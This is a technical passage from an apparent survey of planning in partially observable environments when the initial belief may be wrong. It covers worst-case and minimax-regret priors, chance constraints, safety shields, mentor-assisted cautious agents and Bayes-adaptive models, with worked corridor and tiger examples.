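An adversarial-belief POMDP (AB-POMDP) makes this separation. *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, by Bovy, Probine and colleagues, defines it as a POMDP with the usual transition and observation probabilities but with a set B of initial beliefs in place of a single b0. If V^π(b) is the expected return of policy π from initial belief b, the agent looks for the policy that achieves:

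max over π of [ min over b in B of V^π(b) ]

A natural choice for B is the set of all distributions over some set of starts Q. The worst prior for a plan then puts all its probability on the start where that plan does worst. The designer can also build B from several experts' priors by adding a hidden starting variable that indicates which expert is right. A later section applies the same method to whole environments. A guarantee that holds for each expert's prior also holds for every mixture of those priors, because expected return is linear in the prior.

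Bovy and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent, which chooses a plan, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which chooses the prior. Each side's choice is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Both programs use the plans' alpha-vectors:

- Nature chooses a belief b over Q and the smallest number v such that α·b ≤ v for every plan α.
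- The agent chooses a probability y(α) for each plan and the largest number v such that Σ_α y(α)·α(s) ≥ v for every start s in Q.

The two programs always give the same value v. No plan can earn more than v on average when the start is drawn from nature's belief, and the agent's mixture of plans earns at least v on average from every start.

### Two doors and no listening

Suppose the tiger agent has to open a door at once. Finding the treasure is worth 10. The tiger costs 100 if it is behind the left door but only 20 if it is behind the right. With probability p that the tiger is on the left, the two plans have these expected returns:

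- Open the left door: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p
- Open the right door: 10p − 20(1 − p) = −20 + 30p

The worst-case prior makes the larger of the two plans' values as small as possible. This happens where the values are equal, at p = 30/140 = 0.214, and both plans are then worth −13.6. This prior is far from 0.5, and it doesn't predict where the tiger is, since it depends only on the rewards and the available plans.

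The agent's program has it open the left door with probability 0.214, which happens to equal nature's probability because the treasure is worth the same on both sides. If the tiger is on the left, the agent expects 0.214 × (−100) + 0.786 × 10 = −13.6. If it is on the right, the agent expects 0.214 × 10 + 0.786 × (−20), which is also −13.6.

An agent with a uniform prior would always open the right door, because its expected return is −5, compared with −45 for the left door. This guarantees the agent only −20, which it gets whenever the tiger is on the right.

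Giving an ordinary planner the worst-case prior would not solve the problem, because both doors look equally good at p = 0.214. The planner might always open the right door, which guarantees −20, or always the left, which guarantees −100. The agent gets the better guarantee only by mixing the two plans in the right proportions.

The guarantee of −13.6 is also an average over the agent's random choice. If the tiger is on the left, the robust agent opens that door and loses 100 in 21% of runs. The uniform-prior agent never loses more than 20. If a loss of 100 would end the project, a designer should prefer the uniform-prior agent, although its guaranteed expected return is lower.

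### The AB-HSVI loop

Listing every plan is practical only for small problems. Bovy and colleagues therefore combine the linear programs with HSVI, the bound-narrowing solver described earlier, whose guarantee holds only for the b0 it starts from. The worst-case prior is unknown until the solver has found good plans, so their algorithm, AB-HSVI, updates the prior and the plans together:

1. Set an initial upper bound, and get a lower bound from simple plans that repeat a single action.
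2. Use nature's program to find the worst belief b for the plans found so far.
3. If the bounds at b are less than ε apart, stop.
4. Otherwise, run one HSVI search from b. This adds plans and tightens the bounds.
5. Return to step 2.

The agent's program then gives the probability of each plan. The agent draws one plan at the start of the run and follows it.

When the loop stops, the mixture is within ε of the best possible guarantee. Nature could choose b, so no policy can guarantee more than the upper bound at b. The mixture guarantees the lower bound at b, which is less than ε below the upper bound. If the designer stops the loop early, the lower bound is still a valid guarantee, but it may be far below the best possible one.

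### Tests with birds and rocks

Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on two kinds of problem, with a one-hour limit for each. In the Bird problem, conservation managers protect an endangered species while experts disagree about which actions work best, how reliably surveys reveal the population, or both. They generated the experts' probabilities at random and looked for difficult cases. Of 100 random models with three population levels, three actions and three experts who disagreed about the actions, 65 took less than 30 seconds to solve.

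With these dimensions, the reported problem took 34 minutes when the experts disagreed about both the actions and the surveys, about one minute when they disagreed only about the actions, and 85 seconds when they disagreed only about the surveys. The guaranteed returns were similar, between 68 and 70. Of seven problem sizes, AB-HSVI finished within the hour on five when the experts disagreed only about the surveys, two when they disagreed only about the actions, and one when they disagreed about both.

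The other problem, RockSample, is closer to an unknown start. A robot on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check rocks from a distance, but less reliably the farther away they are. The standard version gives each rock a 50% chance of being good. Bovy and colleagues instead fix the number of good rocks and let nature choose which rocks are good. The table gives their results for a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock.

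| Rocks | Best return if the robot knows which is good | Robust guarantee | Lowest return if it assumes the wrong rock | Seconds to solve the separate models | Seconds to find the robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3–17.7 | 15.6 | −1.4 | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | 15.9–17.6 | 14.2 | −0.9 | 44 | 775 |
| 4 | 17.2–18.1 | 14.4 | −1.4 | 44 | 2,841 |

The robust plan loses at most 3.7 compared with knowing which rock is good, while assuming the wrong rock loses far more. But the computing time rises from about 2 times to 65 times that of solving the separate models. With five rocks, the algorithm did not finish within the hour. By then, its guarantee had reached 10.9, and the upper bound was still 5.2 higher.

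Planning time depends on how far away the rocks are as well as how many there are. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, finding the robust plan took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the robot's start and 1,589 seconds when they were in distant corners.

A designer can describe RockSample as one model with a set of starts or as several environments with one start each. The paper reports in its main text that the version with a set of starts was usually faster, but it reports the opposite in its appendix. The times in the appendix support the second claim, since the version with several environments was faster in five of the seven problems.

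Each comparison policy put all its initial probability on one arrangement of rocks. The paper gives no results for an ordinary plan with a uniform prior over the arrangements, which would be a stronger baseline. Its experiments therefore show that being certain of the wrong arrangement hurts performance, but not how much worst-case planning improves on a uniform prior.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that scales to more than 100,000 environments. It repeatedly finds the environment where the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. In a small example, an obstacle is in one of three places and each collision carries a penalty of 100. A policy tuned to one place averages at least one collision in at least one of the other environments. The robust policy's expected loss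 in its worst environment is equivalent to a 2% chance of one collision. Unlike AB-HSVI, this method is not guaranteed to approach the best robust policy.

### Excess caution and minimax regret

Worst-case planning can lead to much lower average reward in likely situations. In the two-door problem, if the tiger is behind each door equally often, the robust agent averages −13.6, while the uniform-prior agent averages −5.

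The return an agent can guarantee depends heavily on how much freedom nature has. Galesloot and colleagues criticise many robust POMDP methods for letting the environment change completely at every step, and they fix the worst case at the start instead, as Bovy and colleagues do. In the original tiger problem, the agent can guarantee an expected return of 5.16 by listening until one side leads by three reports. If nature could move the tiger before every step, old reports would be useless, and the best guarantee would be −45, from opening a door at random.

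Even with a fixed start, a single case in which every plan does badly can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose a delivery robot has either a good battery or a failing one. A direct route returns 10 with the good battery and −50 with the failing one, while a cautious route returns −40 and −49 respectively. A planner that maximises the worst-case return chooses the cautious route, although it returns 50 less than the direct route if the battery is good and only 1 more if it is failing.

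Minimax regret avoids this. A plan's regret from a given start is how much less it returns than the best plan for that start. The direct route has a regret of 0 with the good battery and 1 with the failing one, while the cautious route has a regret of 50 with the good battery and 0 with the failing one. The mixture of the two routes with the smallest worst-case regret takes the direct route 98% of the time.

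If the designer has a complete list of useful plans, the same linear programs can minimise regret. For each start, the designer first subtracts the best available return from every plan's entry. In the two-door problem this doesn't change the solution, because an agent that knew the start would get 10 either way. In larger problems, finding the best returns requires solving a separate problem for each start. Bovy and colleagues point to research on unsupervised environment design, which uses gradient methods to train agents to minimise regret. Their own algorithm maximises the worst-case return.

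Regret is a poor criterion when the absolute size of a loss matters most. If a return of −50 meant losing the robot and −49 meant saving it, the designer should want the cautious route, although the reward for losing the robot would then probably be wrong.

### Choosing the set

A smaller set usually makes the agent less cautious, but the result can depend heavily on where the designer draws the set's boundary. Suppose the tiger is on the left in 12 of 40 logged starts of the two-door problem. With one imaginary observation, Walley's model gives a probability of "left" between 12/41 and 13/41 (0.293 and 0.317). The robust agent then always opens the right door and guarantees −11.2.

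A 95% confidence interval from the same log runs from about 0.17 to 0.47. This set includes 0.214, so the agent goes back to opening the left door 21% of the time, with a guarantee of −13.6, which is no better than with no log. If the true probability is 0.3, using the wider set lowers the agent's average return by 2.6 per run. But the narrower set allows very little for sampling error. If the true probability were 0.17, always opening the right door would return −14.9 on average, below the −11.2 it was supposed to guarantee.

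Rewards also need a common scale when the set comes from several experts. Bovy and colleagues warn that an expert who uses larger numbers than the others can bias the robust policy towards one environment.

Distributionally robust methods offer a compromise by planning for the worst case within a limited set of probability distributions. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) defines this set with bounds on moments, such as averages and variances. In simulated epidemic control, its policies performed better than ordinary POMDP policies when the assumed distribution was wrong, and they cost less than those of a fully robust POMDP.

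Their uncertainty is about the transition and observation probabilities, not the start. If only the start is uncertain, the approach is equivalent to planning with a smaller set of priors. A distribution over candidate priors affects a plan's expected return only through the average prior, so limits on the distribution amount to limits on that average. An AB-POMDP can already represent these limits.

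### Replanning after an observation

An agent with one prior can update its belief and replan after each observation without undermining its original plan, but for an agent with a set of priors, replanning this way can badly undermine that plan.

Suppose the two-door agent gets one free report before it chooses, and the report is correct 85% of the time. If the agent plans before hearing the report, the best robust policy mixes two plans. With probability 0.714, the agent trusts the report and opens the door away from the reported tiger. Otherwise, it opens the right-hand door whatever it hears. Trusting the report returns −6.5 on average if the tiger is on the left and 5.5 if it is on the right. Always opening the right-hand door returns 10 and −20, respectively. The mixture guarantees an average return of −1.8 wherever the tiger is, compared with −13.6 without a report.

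Now suppose the agent waits for the report, updates every prior in its set and then plans for the worst one. Updating moves the individual probabilities, but the set still contains every probability from 0 to 1. The agent therefore faces the same problem as before the report and opens the left door with probability 0.214 whatever it heard. Its guarantee falls back to −13.6, and further reports have no value to it.

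Replacing the set with the worst-case prior does not fully solve this. That prior puts probability 0.607 on "left" when a report is available and 0.214 when none is. A "right" report lowers the 0.607 to 0.214, where both doors look equally good. The plan made in advance then opens the left door with probability 0.714, but an agent with the same belief and no report should open it with probability 0.214. The agent cannot choose between these probabilities from its current belief alone.

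Nakao and colleagues describe a related result by Rasouli and Saghafian for robust POMDPs in which the agent never learns the true probabilities. Such an agent must track a set of beliefs and the reward that each belief implies it has already collected. Nakao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent learns the true transition and observation probabilities after each step, as power grid operators might once they know the weather. An agent with an unknown start rarely learns its true prior this way. AB-HSVI instead avoids the problem by having the agent make a complete plan at the start and follow it without choosing a new worst case after each observation.

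## Keeping the first actions safe

In the act-first convention, an agent chooses its first action from b0 alone. A wrong initial belief is therefore most dangerous in the first few steps, when the agent may take an irreversible action before observations can correct the belief.

A robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 of a corridor, with a pit just to the left of cell 1. Each command moves it exactly one cell, and its quickest plan begins with a move left. Its initial belief over the three cells is (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), and its designers accept at most a 5% chance that it falls. Moving left first makes it fall only if it starts in cell 1, so the planner calculates a risk of 2% and allows the move. If the robot actually starts in cell 1 on 10% of runs, the risk is 10%, twice the limit.

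A single run gives the designers almost no evidence of the mistake. The robot had a 98% chance of surviving the first move according to its belief, but the true chance was 90%. If it survives, it must have started in cell 2 or 3, so it is now in cell 1 or 2 with equal probability. A second move left would have a 50% risk.

### From stated risk to true risk

Let r(s) be the probability that a plan ends in harm when the environment starts in state s. The plan may include responses to observations, provided the designer fixes them in advance. The stated risk is the average of r(s) weighted by b0, and the true risk is the average weighted by the true initial distribution d. Subtracting one from the other gives:

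true risk − stated risk = Σ_s (d(s) − b0(s)) · r(s) ≤ ½ × (L1 distance from b0 to d)

Since r(s) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the plan is certain to fail from every state that b0 underrates and safe from every other state. Both distributions add up to 1, so b0 underrates some states by the same total as it overrates others, and that total is half the L1 distance.

In the corridor, the true distribution might be (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). Its L1 distance from b0 is 0.16, so the true risk of moving left at once is at most 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, and here it equals that bound. Half the L1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, which is how Cohen and Hutter (2020) define variation distance in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

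The bound adds the same amount to any stated risk, so strict limits are the easiest to break. If half the L1 distance is 0.01, a plan that just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 could have a true risk of 11 in 1,000. A designer can allow for this by subtracting the margin from the limit before planning, but the margin may be as large as the limit or larger. With the corridor's true distribution, raw frequencies from 40 logged starts typically give a margin of about 0.08, more than the 5% risk the designers would accept.

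Checking only the states from which the plan is dangerous takes less data. For a single move left, only the frequency of cell 1 matters. If 59 logged starts include none in cell 1, the designers can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 5%. All of this assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are right.

### Planning within a risk limit

In a chance-constrained POMDP, the goal is to find the plan with the highest expected reward among those that keep the probability of failure within a set limit. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) describes this as separating safety from the reward function, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for falling into the pit.

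Santana and colleagues published RAO*, a widely used solver for these problems, in 2016. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that RAO* searches forward from a belief, building a graph of possible actions and outcomes. It estimates the risk of each branch, removes any that exceed the limit and picks the most rewarding action that remains. At the first step, the search starts from b0, so b0 weights every risk it calculates. In the corridor, RAO* would keep the branch that begins with a move left, because its risk under b0 is only 2%.

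The solver can also miscalculate the risk even when b0 is right. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) warns that if RAO* is stopped early, the risk of its current plan can be much larger than the algorithm's estimate. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) adds that RAO* prunes actions with a test that keeps every safe action but can also keep some that break the risk limit. A designer should therefore recalculate the risk of the finished plan, both from b0 and from less favourable priors.

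RAO* considers only deterministic plans, which can lower the reward it achieves. If b0 correctly gave cell 1 a probability of 0.10, a deterministic plan could not begin with a move left. A randomised plan could move left first on half of its runs, for an overall risk of 5%. That meets the limit on average, but the robot still faces a 10% risk on every run where it moves left.

Large problems with long plans are difficult for these solvers. *ConstrainedZero* addresses this by learning to estimate the probability of failure from a belief. These estimates still depend on the belief being right, so they cannot correct an error in b0. To guard against one, the designer can require the plan to meet the limit for every prior in a set, similar to the worst-case planning described in the previous section.

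### Guarantees that use only the support

A stricter rule bars any action that could cause harm from some state in the belief's support. In the corridor, it bars moving left as long as cell 1 is possible, whether b0 gives that cell a probability of 0.02 or 0.000002. The error that broke the 5% limit doesn't affect this rule, because the belief and the true distribution both have cells 1, 2 and 3 in their support.

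The robot can make moving left safe without observing anything. If it first moves right, its possible cells change from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3, 4}, so one move left cannot reach the pit. Moving right twice makes two moves left safe, and so on.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, develop this idea for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. They call a belief winning if some policy achieves both from it. If one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support, so the exact probabilities in b0 don't affect whether it is winning. A winning region is a set of winning supports.

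A shield is a filter on actions that keeps the agent inside a winning region. At each step, it does the following:

1. Update the set of possible states, using the last action and observation.
2. For each available action, list every support that could result.
3. Block the action if any of those supports lies outside the winning region.
4. Let the agent choose freely among the remaining actions.

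Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. The same shield therefore works for an agent that is still learning the rewards.

Including extra starting states cannot make the shield unsafe. Junges and colleagues show that any support contained in a winning support is also winning, so a shield that works for {1, 2, 3} also works if the robot can actually start only in cells 2 and 3. But leaving out a real starting state can make the shield unsafe. If b0 gives cell 1 probability 0, the shield allows the move left, and the robot falls on 10% of runs.

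The calculation can require a lot of computation because the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so some problems need exponential time. Junges and colleagues avoid listing every support by using a logic solver to search for simple winning policies, then reusing those policies to build more complicated ones. They tested this on 12 grid problems with a limit of 15 minutes each.

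| Problem | States | Possible supports | Time for the search to finish | Time to find a policy for the given start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | 226 s |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | 40 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | under 1 s |

The search finished on all 12 problems, while a standard method that represents all supports symbolically finished on only three. The search can miss part of the largest winning region, although the team found no such gap in these tests. Stopping as soon as a policy covers the given start saves time but gives the agent less freedom. In the Obstacle problem above, stopping early produced a region of about 4.5 billion supports, compared with 380 trillion for the full search.

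Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, used these shields with agents that learn by trial and error. They counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across six kinds of task. Each episode could have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
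| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These counts are for one learning method, though Carr and colleagues report similar patterns with others. The zeros are mathematically guaranteed, provided the model includes every transition that can happen. The experiments also show that the shield can speed up learning. In the Obstacle task, where the agent does not know its exact starting position, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

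Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the set of possible states but no shield. These agents learned faster than agents that had only the raw observations, but they still made unsafe choices, because an agent can know which states are possible without knowing where an action might lead.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies winning regions to planners that choose each action during the run. An agent could then use the probabilities in b0 to seek a high return, while the support of b0 limits which actions it may take.

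### When the shield allows nothing

Ignoring probabilities can make a shield very restrictive. If the corridor had only three cells and a pit at each end, a robot that could start in any cell would have no safe move. A move left might be fatal from cell 1, and a move right might be fatal from cell 3. The shield would block both moves, even if b0 gave the middle cell a probability of 0.999.

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a shield designed only to avoid bad states may block every action. Their shields also keep the goal reachable, which keeps the agent out of dead ends. The supports that meet both conditions form a region, and from each of them at least one action keeps the agent inside it. The agent can therefore run out of allowed actions only if it starts outside the region, which the designer can check before the run.

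Whether the initial support lies inside the region depends heavily on the problem. In the Avoid problem in the table, the region contained nearly all possible supports, while in the Obstacle problem it contained only about one in 760. A broad initial support is more likely to fall outside, because adding possible starts can turn a winning support into a losing one but never the reverse.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to mix a uniform share into the prior, because doing so puts every listed state into the support, and the shield guards against all states in the support equally. A designer can resolve the conflict by using a broad prior for the filter and a narrower set B of possible starts for the shield. The shield's guarantee holds if the true start is in B, so the overall risk is at most the true probability of starting outside B, however inaccurate the rest of b0 is.

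For example, in the corridor with two pits, the designer could set B to the middle cell and require a 95% confidence bound on how often the robot starts elsewhere. This accepts some risk, as a chance constraint does, but the designer has to estimate only one probability.

Noise causes a similar problem. If a move right in the original corridor fails 20% of the time and leaves the robot in place, cell 1 stays in the support no matter how many times the robot tries. After three attempts, the true probability that it is still in cell 1 is 0.10 × 0.2³ = 0.0008. A chance constraint would then allow a move left. A shield would keep blocking it until a reading ruled out cell 1 completely, which a noisy sensor may never do.

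A shield also does not make the agent finish its task, since the agent could stay safe by moving back and forth forever. Junges and colleagues guarantee that it reaches the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action, but they give no limit on how long this takes. In Carr and colleagues' Evade task, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes. The shield in that task also blocked some moves that had only a tiny chance of collision, so it made little difference to the average reward.

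### Safer first steps

An agent can often depend less on b0 by choosing a different first action. The corridor robot might have a sensor that reads "edge" with probability 0.9 in cell 1 and 0.1 in the other cells, and otherwise reads "clear". The table applies when repeated readings have independent errors and moves never fail.

| Plan | Risk according to b0 | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move left at once | 2% | 10% |
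| Look once, move left only after "clear" | 0.2% | 1% |
| Look twice, move left only after two "clear" readings | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Move right, then left | 0 | 0 |

One reading brings the true risk well below 5%, although the prior is still wrong. The robot also makes the right choice after either reading. The true probability of being in cell 1 is 1.2% after "clear" and 50% after "edge".

A tighter version of the risk-transfer bound shows why looking helps. Because the differences between d and b0 add up to zero, the true risk exceeds the stated risk by at most half the L1 distance multiplied by the gap between the plan's highest and lowest r(s). Moving left at once is certain to fail from cell 1 and safe from the others, so this gap is 1. Looking first reduces the gap to 0.1, which cuts the possible error in the stated risk from 8 percentage points to 0.8. If a plan had the same risk from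 every start, errors in b0 would not affect its stated risk.

A planner that relies on b0 may still decide not to look, just as an overconfident agent in the tiger problem opens a door without listening. If the penalty is 1,000 for falling and 30 for looking, including detours after false alarms, the planner expects a reading to save 0.018 × 1,000 = 18 and skips it, even though the real saving is 90.

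A rule that requires a check before any irreversible step prevents this, because it doesn't depend on the prior. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) builds such a rule into a formal logic. The logic separates how plausible a condition is from whether the evidence is strong enough to commit to it, and it blocks an irreversible step when the condition is only plausible. It is meant for cases where committing too early does far more harm than investigating further. Applying the rule to every small risk would waste a great deal of time.

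The check has to be safe too. In Carr and colleagues' Evade task, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

Reversible steps let the agent learn without committing itself. In the corridor, a move right is reversible from all three starting cells. A move left is reversible from cells 2 and 3 but not from cell 1, so the robot can't tell whether a left move is reversible without knowing which cell it is in. To be safe, an agent should treat an action as reversible only if it can undo the action from every state it might be in.

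Some agents have to learn which steps are reversible. In a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), if one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. PAINT, the algorithm in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), trains a classifier to detect irreversible states. The agent tries to avoid these states and requests an intervention if it enters one. This works if a person can free the robot, but not if the robot has been destroyed. PAINT also needs thousands of labels showing which states are reversible, so it offers little protection on the first run in a new environment.

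Waiting is safe only if the situation cannot get worse from any possible start. In the original corridor, the robot can wait indefinitely. Suppose instead that the floor sloped and the robot had a 1% chance of sliding one cell left at each step. Ten steps of waiting would then have a true risk of about 1.2%, slightly more than looking once and then moving left. As long as the robot might be in cell 1, a shield would block waiting but let it move right.

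### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that combines caution with asking for help. It has a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. It can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β.
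2. Find the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest.
3. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from the agent's beliefs, and estimate the return from following the mentor.
4. Ask the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds the policy's worst-case return by a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy.

The level β determines which unlikely possibilities the agent considers. If each starting cell of the corridor counts as a separate world-model, cells 2 and 3 have a total probability of 0.98. An agent with β = 0.95 ignores cell 1 and may move left. With β = 0.98 or more, it includes cell 1 and treats the move as fatal. The agent is therefore more cautious than one that averages over its belief, but it still depends on the probabilities in b0, which a shield does not.

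Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, they imagine a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. While the agent takes this twin into account, causing E looks worthless. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most:

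(1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

The designers do not have to know what E is, which is useful when they cannot list every possible disaster. But the twin must have a positive prior probability, and the bound is weak when that probability is small. If the probability is one in 100,000, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, since the evidence from this period can raise the probability of the true environment.

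The agent also avoids getting stuck when no action looks safe. In the corridor with two pits, a robot that gave each cell a probability of 1/3 would consider all three cells at β = 0.95. Each move could be fatal, so the robot's worst-case return would be zero and it would ask the mentor. Asking helps only if the mentor knows where the robot is, or at least knows a safe way to act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. These results assume that the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They hold in the long run, with no limit on how long the improvement takes. The agent is practical to compute only with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter note that no general bound on lost reward is possible when environments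 can contain traps, which the next section discusses.

### Asking for help without a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the prior over environments with a measure of similarity. At each step, their agent receives an input, then either acts or asks a mentor. Its score is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. They assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and any loss of safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two.

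This assumption is not enough to make the agent both safe and independent. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Then, as T grows, the agent's added risk over the mentor's and the share of steps it spends asking both approach zero.

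*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice after trying one.

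The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for an earlier request for help in which the mentor chose that action in a similar state. If there is none within a set distance, the agent asks the mentor for help. At the first step there are no earlier requests, so the agent always asks. Its first action is therefore as safe as the mentor's, and it never takes an irreversible first action on its own judgement.

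The agent can take a very long time to become independent. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on requests over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 3% of steps when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that data collected in advance could reduce requests.

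They also assume the agent sees the full state and measures distances perfectly, but the corridor robot can do neither. If its cells look alike and it compares only its readings, it cannot tell cell 1 from cell 2. Once the mentor had told it to move left from cell 2, it would treat the same move as familiar in cell 1 and fall into the pit without asking. The robot could compare beliefs instead of readings, but it would need an initial belief again.

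## Priors over whole environments

The previous sections mostly assumed that the agent knows the rules of its environment and is unsure only of the state. It may also be unsure of the rules. For example, it may not know which of several maps describes the building, or how often a machine breaks. If the designer makes the environment's identity part of the state, uncertainty about the rules becomes uncertainty about the starting state.

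### Adding the environment to the state

Suppose there are n candidate environments. Environment i has its own transitions T_i, observation probabilities O_i, rewards R_i and distribution of starting states b_i. The designer replaces each state s with a pair (s, i) and defines a single POMDP over the pairs:

- T((s′, i′) | (s, i), a) = T_i(s′ | s, a) if i′ = i, and 0 otherwise
- O(o | a, (s′, i)) = O_i(o | a, s′)
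- R((s, i), a) = R_i(s, a)
- b0(s, i) = w(i) · b_i(s)

Here w(i) is the prior probability of environment i. With three candidate maps of the 26-position corridor, the combined problem has 78 states, and an ordinary filter can track the map and the position together.

After a history of actions and observations h, the probability of environment i is proportional to w(i) · P_i(h), where w(i) is its prior probability and P_i(h) is the probability that it would produce those observations in response to those actions. Like the tiger's position, the environment never changes, so only observations can correct a wrong prior. They can do so only if the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability and the candidate environments give the observations different probabilities.

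*Multi-Environment POMDPs* uses this construction to turn a set of environments into an adversarial-belief POMDP, but adds an initial step so that the imaginary opponent chooses only the environment, not the starting state within it. Each run begins in a state that records only i. The agent takes one forced action for no reward, and the environment then draws a starting state from b_i. Dividing later rewards by the discount factor makes up for the delay.

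### Learning unknown probabilities

A transition probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite list of environments often isn't enough. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP (BA-POMDP) handles this by adding counts to the hidden state. The counts record how often each transition and observation has occurred, starting from imaginary counts that express the prior. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the BA-POMDP to Ross and colleagues.

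Suppose a machine is working today, and the agent's prior for its daily chance of breaking is equivalent to having seen 1 breakdown in 20 days, or 5%. The next day, a test reports a fault. The test does this for 80% of broken machines and 10% of working ones, so the probability that the machine has broken is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) = 0.296. If it has broken, the counts are now 2 breakdowns in 21 days, for an estimated daily chance of 9.5%. Otherwise they are 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The agent keeps both possibilities in its belief, and its average estimate, weighted by probability, rises to 6.2%.

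*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses an initial belief that combines the usual b0 over physical states with a point mass on the starting counts. The agent is still uncertain about the probabilities, because the counts represent a distribution over their possible values. The larger the total count, the more slowly the agent's estimates change. Starting counts of 1 breakdown in 20 days and 5 in 100 days both give an estimate of 5%, but seeing one more breakdown would raise the first estimate to 9.5% and the second to only 5.9%.

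The counts have to be hidden because the agent doesn't see which transition occurred, as *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains. The same method works when the agent sees the physical state. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how adding the unknown parameters to the state turns a fully observed problem into a POMDP. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), a robot uses a BA-POMDP to learn about a human partner whose trust and preferences it can't observe and whose reactions it can't predict.

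A planner for a BA-POMDP tries an unfamiliar action when the expected benefit of learning exceeds the expected loss, both calculated from the prior, so it needs no separate rule for when to experiment. For the fully observed version, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the resulting policy can't be expected to do better than one made with full knowledge of the environment. The two policies do equally well if, for example, the prior contains only the true environment.

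*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) notes the drawback that the number of counts grows with the square of the number of states, while each observation updates only one count. The 26-position corridor with one action and two readings needs 26 × 26 × 2 = 1,352 counts. The paper's alternative records which variables influence which others and keeps counts only for those links. The designer may not know the links either, so the links also become part of the hidden state.

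### The universal prior and AIXI

A designer who lists maps or chooses counts has already decided what kind of environment the agent might face. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, instead covers every environment that a computer program can describe. It gives environment ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

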